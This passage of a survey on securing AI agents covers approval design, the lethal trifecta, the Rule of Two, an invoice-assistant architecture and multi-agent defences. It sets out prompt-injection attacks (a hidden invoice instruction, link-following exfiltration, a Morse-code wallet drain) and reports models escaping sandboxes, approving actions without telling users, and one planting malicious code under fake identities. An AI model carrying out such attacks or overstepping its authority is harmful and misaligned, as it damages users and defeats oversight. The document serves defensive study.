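Zhong and colleagues propose to avoid many approval requests by making the agent's changes reversible. Their system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the user's files. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original alone until the user accepts the changes. The agent can see what each command did and go back to an earlier state. Reading a password or other secret cannot be undone, so the agent still needs the user's approval to open sensitive files. The user decides once per file, and that decision covers every command that tries to open it.

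On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 interactions with the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. It completed about as many tasks either way (99% with YoloFS, 98% without). Codex, which runs commands in a sandbox and asks the user only when a command has to run outside it, also needed 0.4.

Zhong and colleagues then tested 11 tasks in which a routine command had a harmful hidden side effect. In one, a tool for tidying code also deleted documentation. The agent detected the damage and reversed it in eight of the tasks. In the other three, it treated the changes as a normal part of the job, such as settings files being overwritten during an installation.

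In those three cases, the user's final review is the only remaining protection. The experiment used software to answer the requests, so it does not show whether people would notice a few harmful changes in a long list. YoloFS replaces many small decisions with a few larger ones, as endorsement does. Its advantage is that the user judges what has happened to the files instead of predicting what a command will do.

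### Commercial agents and automated review

Michael and Roesner compared 21 research proposals for user permissions with five commercial agents. They found three common aims among the proposals: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement by something more predictable than a model. Each aim appears in 11 or 12 proposals, but no proposal fully achieves all three. They consider Prudentia one of the closest but fault it for relying too much on the user. This criticism is compatible with the results of Kolluri and colleagues, because Prudentia still requires input from the user, though much less than a basic agent does.

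Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Companies update these products often, so some details may have changed. The agents tended to ask for approval either very often or rarely. ChatGPT in chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to grant it in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions, and it opened Gmail without asking.

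The main alternative to frequent approval requests is automated review, in which a model decides whether an action may proceed. In Codex it is off by default, and once a user turns it on, it applies to every tool in the session. Even when a tool was set to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Claude Code has an optional auto mode in which a model makes all approval decisions, and another mode that skips approval.

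Automated review saves people's attention, but it is a probabilistic defence, and Wang and colleagues note that an injection may fool the reviewer as well as the agent. Yan cites a stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond the user's authority. The models Jing tested were also unreliable at judging disguised commands.

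A reviewing model may still do better than its user in ordinary conditions. In Yan's experiment, a small test without an attacker, the model flagged all seven extra actions for the participants to decide on, along with three of the 11 required ones. The participants approved 46% of the extra actions. If the software had refused every action the model flagged, it would have stopped all seven extra actions but also blocked three that the user needed.

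A reviewer that chooses which actions a person sees reduces interruptions, but it can let a dangerous action through without the person seeing it. If the reviewer can only add approval requests to those that fixed policies already require, its mistakes cannot weaken the policies. However, this does not reduce the number of approvals, so a developer who wants fewer interruptions has to accept some risk from the reviewer or write policies that allow more actions without approval.

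### Permitted actions that complete a forbidden workflow

Even an attentive person can approve a harmful action if the approval request leaves out the steps that led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for approval to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and only the earlier steps reveal that the file contains the raw rows the user wanted to withhold.

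A reader label on the invoice rows could stop the email. But the totals come from the same rows and would inherit the label, so the permitted-flow policy would block the legitimate email too. Somebody has to judge whether a particular file contains only totals.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen to help with that judgement. Software records what the agent does and which files it uses to create other files, without relying on the agent's account. The screen quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and describes the combined effect of the agent's actions in one sentence. In the example, the reviewer reads that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer makes the decision and can open the records behind the statement.

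In their experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
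| The same facts, organised around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The plain log and the new screen contain the same facts, and the adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new screen, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The new screen may therefore be no safer than the log, although people decided somewhat faster with it. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people made 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with each screen.

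Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to stay alert. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless requests in a row will probably do worse.

A careful decision also took about twice as long as a quick one, although both count equally towards approval load. Labels could make up for the extra time by reducing the number of approvals. The basic agent needed 48.2 approvals, which would take about 13 minutes at the quick pace of 16.3 seconds each. FIDES needed 18.8, which would take about 10 minutes at the careful pace of 33.2 seconds each. This comparison is rough because the tasks and people differ, but it suggests that designers could use the time labels save for more careful review of the remaining requests.

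The recording software can also block actions without asking anyone. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When Hossain and colleagues let it block the violations it found and the actions it lacked the evidence to judge, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. The approval screen depends on the same software, so a reviewer who trusts the screen's one-sentence statement is unlikely to catch a violation that the software missed.

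## Deciding subtask by subtask

Fixed plans, labels and approvals all have drawbacks, so a developer should use them only where a subtask needs them. Five questions about each subtask can help the developer decide. The questions draw together research on these designs, but they are not a published standard, and no experiment has tested them as a whole.

| Question about the subtask | Answer | What follows |
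|---|---|---|
| Can ordinary code do it reliably? | Yes | No model |
| Does it involve reading untrusted content? | Yes | A quarantined model |
| Does its output select a consequential action or a recipient? | Yes, after reading untrusted content | No model, unless every possible choice is acceptable |
| Can someone undo a mistake? | No | A check by code or a person before the action |
| Can software hold the output to a small, checkable type? | No | The output goes to a person, never to a planner |

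If ordinary code can do a subtask reliably, a model should not do it, however capable the model is. Code gives the same answer every time, costs almost nothing to run, and cannot be persuaded by the text it processes to do something else. But some code is reliable only on familiar inputs. Code that reads the amount from one supplier's invoices, for example, may fail on another supplier's layout.

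The answers also rule a model out if it reads untrusted content and its output selects an action. If the action is a payment, for example, whoever wrote the content can choose who gets paid. Quarantining the model doesn't help, because the harm comes through the one output it is supposed to produce. The exception is a choice in which every option is acceptable, such as which of two folders to put a file in. A model that reads only trusted text may select actions, as a planner does.

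A model can be given untrusted content to read as long as it is quarantined, with no access to tools. Much of a model's value lies in reading what strangers write, and a model without tools does no harm until something acts on its output. Whether a mistake can be undone mostly affects when the model's work should be checked. A user can review changes to files afterwards if the software has kept the old versions, but a payment has to be checked before it is made.

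A value restricted to a small type, such as an amount or one of five categories, can hold almost no instructions, so software can safely pass it to a later step. An amount can still be false, and catching that requires an independent figure to check it against. Free text can contain instructions, so a person should read it before anything depends on it.

### The lethal trifecta

Judging subtasks one at a time can miss a danger that comes from combining them. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) gives the example of an agent with two add-ons, one for reading email and one for sending it, each harmless on its own. An attacker posing as a business partner writes to the user to request emails about an audit. The user asks the agent to check the inbox and "handle what's needed", and the agent sends the attacker the emails.

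Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, read text that an attacker may have written, and send information to outsiders. An injection in that text can make the agent collect the data and send it to the attacker. One GitHub tool had all three abilities by itself, since it could read private code, read public issues, which anyone can write, and publish proposed changes. Willison advises people who mix tools from different sources to avoid combining all three abilities, and considers filters that catch 95% of attacks inadequate for security.

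External communication is usually the easiest power to remove, according to Willison's later posts, collected in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. It is harder to remove completely. Claude's tool for fetching web pages could open only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search, or found on a page it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the model to spell out the user's name by following them. The site's owner could then read the user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of visits. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

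One objection is that the trifecta covers only theft of data. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) records an incident in which an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X and got two AI agents to transfer tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, without needing any private data. According to a summary of a March 2026 talk, *Lethal Bifecta*, Andrew Bullen, who leads AI security at the payments company Stripe, uses the term "lethal bifecta" for the two conditions that are enough for such an attack, untrusted content and the power to take a sensitive action. Stripe therefore limits outgoing traffic to guard against theft and uses human review to guard against harmful actions, because neither control can replace the other.

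Others object that the rule is too absolute now that models resist most injections. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code's auto mode in which all 720 attacks across 72 scenarios failed, and one of its staff described the result as "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would like to believe this but wants independent confirmation. He doubts that any reviewing model could detect a malicious software package that a project's instructions present as a routine download. The test is also small. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the true success rate of attacks could be as high as about 4%. Real attackers can also choose their own scenarios.

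### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to harmful actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or through another reliable check. The email assistant in Meta's example could comply in three ways. It could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C.

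An agent may also change configuration during a session. It could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Dongol's proofs imply that such an agent must start with no private data in memory.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule as the best practical advice available because it covers changes of state as well as theft. The same post discusses an experiment in which attackers adapted to each of 12 published defences and got past all of them, most more than 90% of the time.

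Critics point out that an agent with A and C can do damage even without private data. Meta's definition of B also includes sensitive systems, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. This makes the rule stricter than its name suggests, because almost every consequential action touches a sensitive system. An agent that reads strangers' text and can take such an action already has all three properties, so for harmful actions the Rule of Two reduces to Bullen's pair.

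Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that sending only to trusted recipients prevents leaks to outsiders, but an injection could still make the assistant ask a colleague to approve a risky change or ignore an alert. Meta also leaves open whether saving to an agent's own memory counts as changing state. If it doesn't, an injection can save an instruction that enters the next session, as happened in the attack on ChatGPT's memory.

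Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it doesn't cover an agent's ordinary mistakes or users who confirm warnings without reading them. The rule works best as a quick check on a whole design, and a developer still has to decide what each model may output.

### An assistant for supplier invoices

An assistant that handles supplier invoices needs every power these rules are meant to limit, because it reads mail from outsiders, uses the company's financial records and pays people. The table divides the job so that no model has all three powers. The monthly figures are invented for illustration. An exception is an invoice that the software stops and passes to a clerk, and an approval is a routine request for a person's consent.

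| Subtask | Who does it | Limit on the output | Items per month | Exceptions | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | Code fetches it, and a quarantined model sorts it | Invoice, other or unsure | 1,000 invoices | 10 | 0 |
| Extracting the amount | Quarantined model | Amount, currency, invoice number, order number, account number | 990 | 30 | 0 |
| Matching the order | Code | Match or no match | 960 | 60 | 0 |
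| Choosing the bank account | Code | The account in the supplier's record | 900 | 10 | 0 |
| Authorising | Code up to $10,000, a manager above it | Yes or no | 890 | 0 | 40 |
| Paying | Code | One payment per authorised invoice | 890 | 0 | 0 |
| Replying | Code for standard replies, a quarantined model for other drafts | Fixed template, or a draft that a clerk sends | 890 standard replies, 50 drafts | 0 | 50 |
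| Total | | | | 110 | 90 |

Staff make 200 decisions a month, about ten each working day, and 850 payments go out without a staff decision. An agent that asked before every payment would need up to 1,000 approvals, and most people would stop reading the requests. In a test Willison discusses, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid developers refused a clearly dangerous command that appeared among routine requests.

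**Reading and extracting.** Code can't reliably find the amount in hundreds of invoice layouts, so a model reads each email in a separate call. Quarantine is necessary because injections are easy to hide in invoices. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that people attacking agents often added their instruction to the bottom of a plausible invoice, with no other disguise. This worked on Claude Opus 4.7 in at least one case, although more elaborate messages often failed. Here an injection can make the model return a wrong value or ignore an invoice. An ignored invoice leads to a late payment, which the company can fix when the supplier complains.

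**Matching.** Code looks up the order number and compares the supplier, the amount and the delivery record. It also checks that the company hasn't already paid for the order. If an injection turns 90 into 900, the invoice no longer matches and goes to a clerk. Some companies allow small differences, which lets suppliers overcharge slightly. On invoices worth $500,000 a month (another invented figure), a 2% tolerance could cost up to $10,000 a month.

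**Choosing the account.** No model should choose the account, because the choice determines who receives the money and a payment is hard to recover. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes an invoice with hidden text that makes an assistant replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's. Its suggested controls include having a person confirm bank accounts, though it warns that staff can't check invoice details at scale. Looking up the account in the company's own records makes most of those confirmations unnecessary.

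The model still influences who gets paid, because the order number it extracts determines the supplier. This is acceptable because code limits the choice to suppliers who have delivered an unpaid order for that amount. At worst, the company pays a genuine supplier for goods it has received. The model also extracts the account number printed on the invoice, but code only compares it with the one on record. If they differ, the invoice becomes an exception, so an attacker who falsifies the number can delay a payment but can't redirect it.

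The weak point is then the supplier record. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center puts 2025 losses from business email compromise, a fraud that often redirects payments, at $3 billion. The British accountancy body ICAEW lists unexplained changes of bank details and suppliers that nobody can verify through trusted channels among the signs of a fake invoice. A clerk should therefore add or change accounts only after calling the supplier on a number from an independent source. A model that reads email should have no access to these records, even to suggest a change, because a well-written suggestion may persuade the clerk to skip the call.

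**Authorising and paying.** An ordinary agent can reach the point of payment with the wrong payee selected. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a banking assistant with a Contoso invoice containing a note written by an automated attack tool. In one run, the assistant selected Alice, the attacker's choice, as payee and asked the user to confirm. The test ended there without a payment, so the only remaining safeguard was the user noticing the wrong payee.

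Signing the payment would not have corrected the payee. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) studies Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses cryptographically signed mandates to authorise purchases, and notes that the mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning behind it. In the invoice job, authorisation depends on the company's records and a spending limit, neither of which an email can change. The limit also needs a rule against splitting bills, or a supplier could divide a $30,000 bill into four smaller ones to avoid the manager's review.

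**Replying.** Most replies only confirm a payment date, so code can fill in a template. When a supplier asks something unusual, a quarantined model drafts an answer using only that email and the records for the invoice, so an injection can't make it reveal another supplier's prices. Code takes the recipient's address from the supplier's record, and a clerk reads the draft before sending it.

### Ten applications compared

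Orders and delivery records make the invoice job unusually easy to check. Many jobs have no such records, as the ten case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues show. The case studies describe applications without testing them, so they are evidence of what each design permits, but not of how well it performs. The division of work is fairly clear in six of the ten.

| Application | What the model does in a safer design | What an attacker can still do |
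|---|---|---|
| File assistant | Sorts each file separately into a fixed category | Get the malicious file put in the wrong place |
| Email and calendar assistant | Plans from the request alone, and a quarantined model drafts | Alter a draft, or hide private data in it as invisible characters |
| Customer service chatbot | Matches a request to an approved list | Trigger a listed action |
| Booking assistant | Plans first, then rates each hotel separately | Inflate one hotel's rating |
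| Product recommender | Reduces each review to fixed categories | Add one very favourable review |
| Medication leaflet chatbot | Finds passages, which the software displays word for word | Get a relevant warning left out |

**The SQL agent** answers questions from a company's databases, such as which of two products has better sales prospects. In the simplest version, a model writes a query, reads the results and revises the query until it outputs a final answer. Because the model reads the results, anyone who can write to the database can inject instructions. In the safer version, the model writes the query and a program that analyses the results and draws the charts, but it never reads the data.

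The test supports this division, because code can do the analysis once someone has written it. But the model can't notice that a column is half empty and try another. The model's output is also a program, which no small type can describe, so the sandbox and the database have to impose the limits. The program runs in a sandbox with only the connections it needs, and the database should give the agent no more access than the user has. Even then, someone can use a malicious question to extract any data the agent is allowed to read.

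**Résumé screening** resembles invoice extraction at first. An applicant can hide white text that tells the model to rank the applicant first, or to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. In the design by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, one model draws up criteria from the job description, another reads each résumé and returns values such as years of experience, and software ranks the applicants. Under this design, an injection can raise the attacker's own score but can't lower a particular rival's.

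Summaries need more care, because a model that reads the best résumés together is exposed to all of them, and an attacker can get into that group by tailoring a résumé to the public job advertisement. The researchers suggest that a planner write a sentence with gaps, such as "Candidate A has ___ more years of experience than Candidate B." Quarantined models extract the years from each résumé, and code subtracts them to fill the gap.

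The software can check an invoice against the matching order, but it has nothing to check a résumé against. The model may report 15 years of experience because of an injection or because the applicant lied. Showing the recruiter the passage behind each value would expose an injection but not a lie. Mistakes are also hard to correct, because nobody follows up on a good applicant whom the software ranked 200th.

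**The medical diagnosis chatbot** stands between a patient and a doctor. A model summarises the patient's symptoms and searches a medical database. If it finds no suitable answer, it asks a doctor, then explains the diagnosis to the patient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worry about a patient who manipulates the explanation to make the service look incompetent or abusive. They propose three increasingly strict designs:

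1. The software deletes the patient's message before the model writes the explanation. An injection can still survive in the summary of symptoms.
2. The software deletes the summary as well. The explanation then can't respond to anything the patient said.
3. The software accepts the summary only as fixed fields with no free text. This leaves no room for an injection, but the patient's symptoms have to fit the form.

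The model never makes the diagnosis, which is correct under the test. But the doctor relies on the model's summary. If the model leaves out chest pain, the form is still valid and the doctor has no reason to ask about it. This is a more serious danger than an embarrassing explanation, and it can happen without an attacker. Showing the doctor the patient's own words as well would reduce the risk but take up some of the doctor's time.

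**The software engineering agent** reads documentation, installs packages and changes code. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a quarantined model reduces outside documentation to a formal list of functions. The programming model receives only that list, without the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

Asking the user to approve downloads is easy to get around. A hijacked agent can add a line that uses a malicious package, and the user will probably install the package when the program fails to run. The agent's code can also do harm later, when someone runs it. Small types can protect the model's input here, but not its output, which has to be free-form code.

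### When judgement is the job

The test works well when a model only has to read something and code or a person can check the result. It gives no clear result when the company wants the model's judgement itself. Suppose a supplier's invoice is $80 above the order, with a note that the delivery took two trips, and someone has to decide whether the charge is fair. The answer can be restricted to yes or no, but code has no record to check it against, and the only evidence is the supplier's own note.

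A clerk could decide, but should see the supplier's original note, because the supplier's words may slant a model's summary of it. If there are too many disputes for a clerk to handle, the company can let the model decide and limit the cost of its mistakes. Suppose the model may accept differences of up to $20. The company could then lose at most $1,200 a month on the 60 invoices that fail to match. But suppliers who discover the limit can add $20 to all 1,000 invoices, which would cost the company $20,000. Code therefore also needs to enforce a monthly limit for each supplier.

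Limits like these suit decisions whose harm can be added up in money, but not tasks like ranking job applicants or summarising symptoms, where one bad judgement can seriously affect one person. For those tasks, applying the test can keep an attacker from changing other people's results, but it can't establish whether the model's judgement is good enough for the task. That requires evidence of the model's accuracy on similar cases and a comparison with the people who would otherwise decide.

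The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the work. "Handle this invoice" fails the test as a single subtask because it combines untrusted mail with payments. If the developer divides it into seven subtasks, a model can do useful work in three of them. Fixing a bug can't be divided this way because nobody can list the subtasks beforehand. The developer can then restrict only the agent's environment, by giving it a copy of the code, no passwords and no access to the live system until someone has reviewed the changes.

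## Whether the principle holds as models and systems grow

A company can confine an invoice assistant because the job is well understood and the company's records are easy to check. Recommending limited discretion for AI systems in general requires five broader claims:

1. Developers cannot make models reliably resistant to injection.
2. The software that enforces the limits is sound.
3. The planner is trustworthy.
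4. Guarantees for single agents carry over to systems of several agents.
5. Confinement costs less usefulness as models become more able.

If models learned to resist every prompt injection, confinement would mainly guard against the models' own mistakes. If the enforcing software, the planner or the links between agents were unreliable, confinement could fail without anyone noticing. If confinement were too burdensome, few developers would use it.

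### How well models resist injection

The best evidence that models stay vulnerable is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. In its experiment, which Willison discusses, adaptive attacks got past all 12 published defences tested. The originally reported success rates of attacks against most of those defences were near zero. The attacks generally work in a loop. The attacker, which can be a program, another model or a person, writes candidate texts, scores how well each one does, and uses the scores to write better ones.

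One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the attacker's words are not the last thing in the prompt. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against defences of this kind, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack text presented the attacker's actions as steps in a credential check that had to be completed before the user's request, so repeating the request doesn't help against it.

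Most of those defences were added to older models, and the newest models do much better. The figures below come from system cards, in which developers publish their tests of a new model, and from press reports on those cards. The Decoder reports the result for Claude Opus 5's browser agent, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest are from Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, which uses a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions.

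| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' models | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 24% to 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | 3.77% |

The zero result is the best objection to the claim that injection will remain a problem. According to VentureBeat, attacks in May 2026 on the browser agent of an earlier model, Opus 4.8, succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. If progress continues at this rate, confinement may come to seem excessive for a problem that training has nearly solved.

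But these rates depend heavily on which attacks the testers use. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. After Gray Swan added new attacks and scenarios, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model, and the figure for Fable 5 rose from 2.8% to 6.5%.

Repeated attempts also help the attacker. Anthropic's card includes a test in which a trained attacking program made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Some runs added probes, which inspect tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction.

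| Model, with extended reasoning on | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

With probes on, fewer than one attempt in 250 succeeded against Opus 5, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 11 of the 40 scenarios. The test is harsh because the attacking program had trained on the same scenarios and real attackers rarely get 200 tries. However, the program had trained against earlier Claude models and did not adapt to the new ones, which makes the test more lenient.

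The table also doesn't support the idea that resistance simply rises with ability. Sonnet 5 is less capable than Fable 5.1 but resisted far better. The comparison is imperfect because the older Opus 4.8 takes over some of Fable 5.1's runs when a safety filter triggers.

A single attack attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeds against Fable 5.1 about 0.1% of the time. Even a rate this low can matter, because a text that works on one user will probably work on many, and Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

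The evidence therefore supports the claim that nobody has yet demonstrated resistance good enough to be the only safeguard for high-stakes actions that are hard to reverse. That is enough to make the case for confinement, even though nobody has proved that developers *cannot* make models resistant. For low-stakes, reversible actions, the best current models may already be resistant enough.

### Whether the enforcing software holds

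Confinement moves trust from the model to ordinary software, such as CaMeL's interpreter or the sandbox around a coding agent. That software can have bugs, and models have become very good at finding them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, with safeguards off and no active defenders. OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber ability covers models that can develop working attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human help.

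Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that several OpenAI models used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems.

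Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the newer model is better at finding vulnerabilities but less likely to leave its sandbox in controlled tests. This improvement in behaviour is welcome, but a design that relies on it is once again a probabilistic defence.

The best reply is that the same abilities can make the software sounder. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to be so slow that verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

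A proof covers only the property it states. In one of Anthropic's examples, the property is that single-threaded test programs built from a particular library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Such a proof would not reveal a badly written policy or an email mistakenly labelled as trusted. Attackers can also search for flaws in anything not yet verified, which includes most software in use.

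The risk that a more capable model will defeat the software restricting it depends on how much discretion the model has. Suppose a quarantined model must return one of five categories, and the software rejects anything else. The model's answer reaches only the code that compares it with five words. Developers can verify that code completely, and even a highly skilled attacker could do little with it. A coding agent in a sandbox can run any program, so it can probe the operating system for flaws for as long as the job lasts. Narrow discretion therefore makes the enforcing software easier to trust, while a general-purpose sandbox is weakest against the most capable models, which most need to be contained.

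### A planner that errs or acts badly

CaMeL, FIDES and the dual-model pattern all protect the planner from untrusted text and then trust its decisions, but a planner can do harm even without a prompt injection.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as an exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the Institute deliberately left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to persuade the developers to accept it.

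The Institute's own account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), reports that no harm resulted. When the researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful, so the attacks cannot be explained simply by a lack of information or an inability to judge it. A hacking exercise with safeguards off is a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave in an office, but it is enough to show that a planner's good conduct is not guaranteed.

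Labels would have done little here, because these actions came from the model's pursuit of its task, not from untrusted text. Control-flow integrity would not have helped either, because a bad planner can put harmful actions in the plan from the start. A planner can also put ordinary mistakes in the plan. If it invents an email address, software that trusts the whole plan will treat the address as though the user had typed it.

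Limiting what the model can do under any plan works better. If the software had allowed connections only to the simulated network, and that limit had held, the model could not have reached the real developers, whatever it decided. The Institute no longer turns on internet access by default in these tests. IntentCap's check against the user's own selections and the spending cap in the invoice job also apply to every plan.

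The same reasoning covers a planner that someone tampered with before release. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, considers a hidden rule in a model or its memory that stays inactive until a later message triggers it. Testing may never find the trigger, but an agent without permission to delete protected data still cannot delete it. Matsuoka found no public record of the complete attack, though researchers have demonstrated its parts separately.

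Recent tests offer some evidence that planners are becoming more trustworthy. In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and advises reading the results alongside evidence that models can tell when they are being tested. Similarly, in the Institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested.

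It is therefore safer to limit the planner's discretion too than to assume the planner is trustworthy. Rules that apply to every plan are less precise than labels, because they have to allow every legitimate plan.

### Guarantees across several agents

Many systems now divide a job among several agents, one of which, the orchestrator, assigns subtasks to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that such a system can be insecure even when every agent in it is secure.

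They built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and no data-flow policies. An orchestrator could call on an SQL agent, which queried a database, and a notification agent, which sent emails and Slack messages. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' data to an outside email address. The attack then unfolded as follows:

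1. The orchestrator's planner wrote a program to get the data from the SQL agent, have a quarantined model summarise it, and ask the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The SQL agent's planner wrote a program with a single query. Neither planner saw the data, so the injection changed neither program.
3. The orchestrator's program pasted the summary, with the injected instruction in it, into its request to the notification agent.
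4. The notification agent treated that request as coming from its user. Its planner therefore read the injected instruction and wrote a program with two actions, the Slack message to Julie and an email to the outsider.

Each agent met CaMeL's requirement, since its planner read only what its own user had sent. The failure occurred in the handover, where untrusted text became a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

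They also prove that the problem is general for systems arranged as a tree, where each agent except the top one has exactly one parent that calls it. The proof assumes that the agents are reasonably flexible, and it counts the other agents that an agent can call as tools. It assumes that for any agent and any of its tools, some request makes the agent use the tool and return the result. It also assumes that for any two of an agent's tools, some request makes the agent use one and pass something based on the result to the other.

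Under these assumptions, a system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually. Take an agent A with such a tool. Since A is not alone, it has a child or a parent:

- If A has a child, some request makes A use the tool and write the result into its instruction to the child. The child's planner then reads untrusted data.
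- If A has a parent, some request makes A return the result to the parent, which writes it into a second instruction to A. This time A's own planner reads it.

The theorem shows that at least one request breaks the system, but many others can still be safe. Its assumptions are mild enough that most useful systems of agents would meet them.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, removes the ability to write retrieved data into an instruction. Every call to another agent has two parts, a message and a set of variables. These two calls, simplified from the paper's example, show the difference:

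```
# CaMeL in each agent separately
slack_agent("Send Dora this message: " + feedback)

# multi-CaMeL
slack_agent("Send the provided text to the recipient.",
            variables={"recipient": "Dora", "text": feedback})
```

The receiving planner reads only the message. Its program fetches the variables at run time, as it would any tool result. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so a mistake by the parent agent cannot break this rule. Each variable keeps its tags, so the next agent can enforce the same policies. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of a program runs, as it can in a single CaMeL agent.

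To test this, the researchers split the tools in each AgentDojo suite among two to four specialised agents and put an orchestrator above them. They ran all 949 pairs of user task and injected task with each of five models.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
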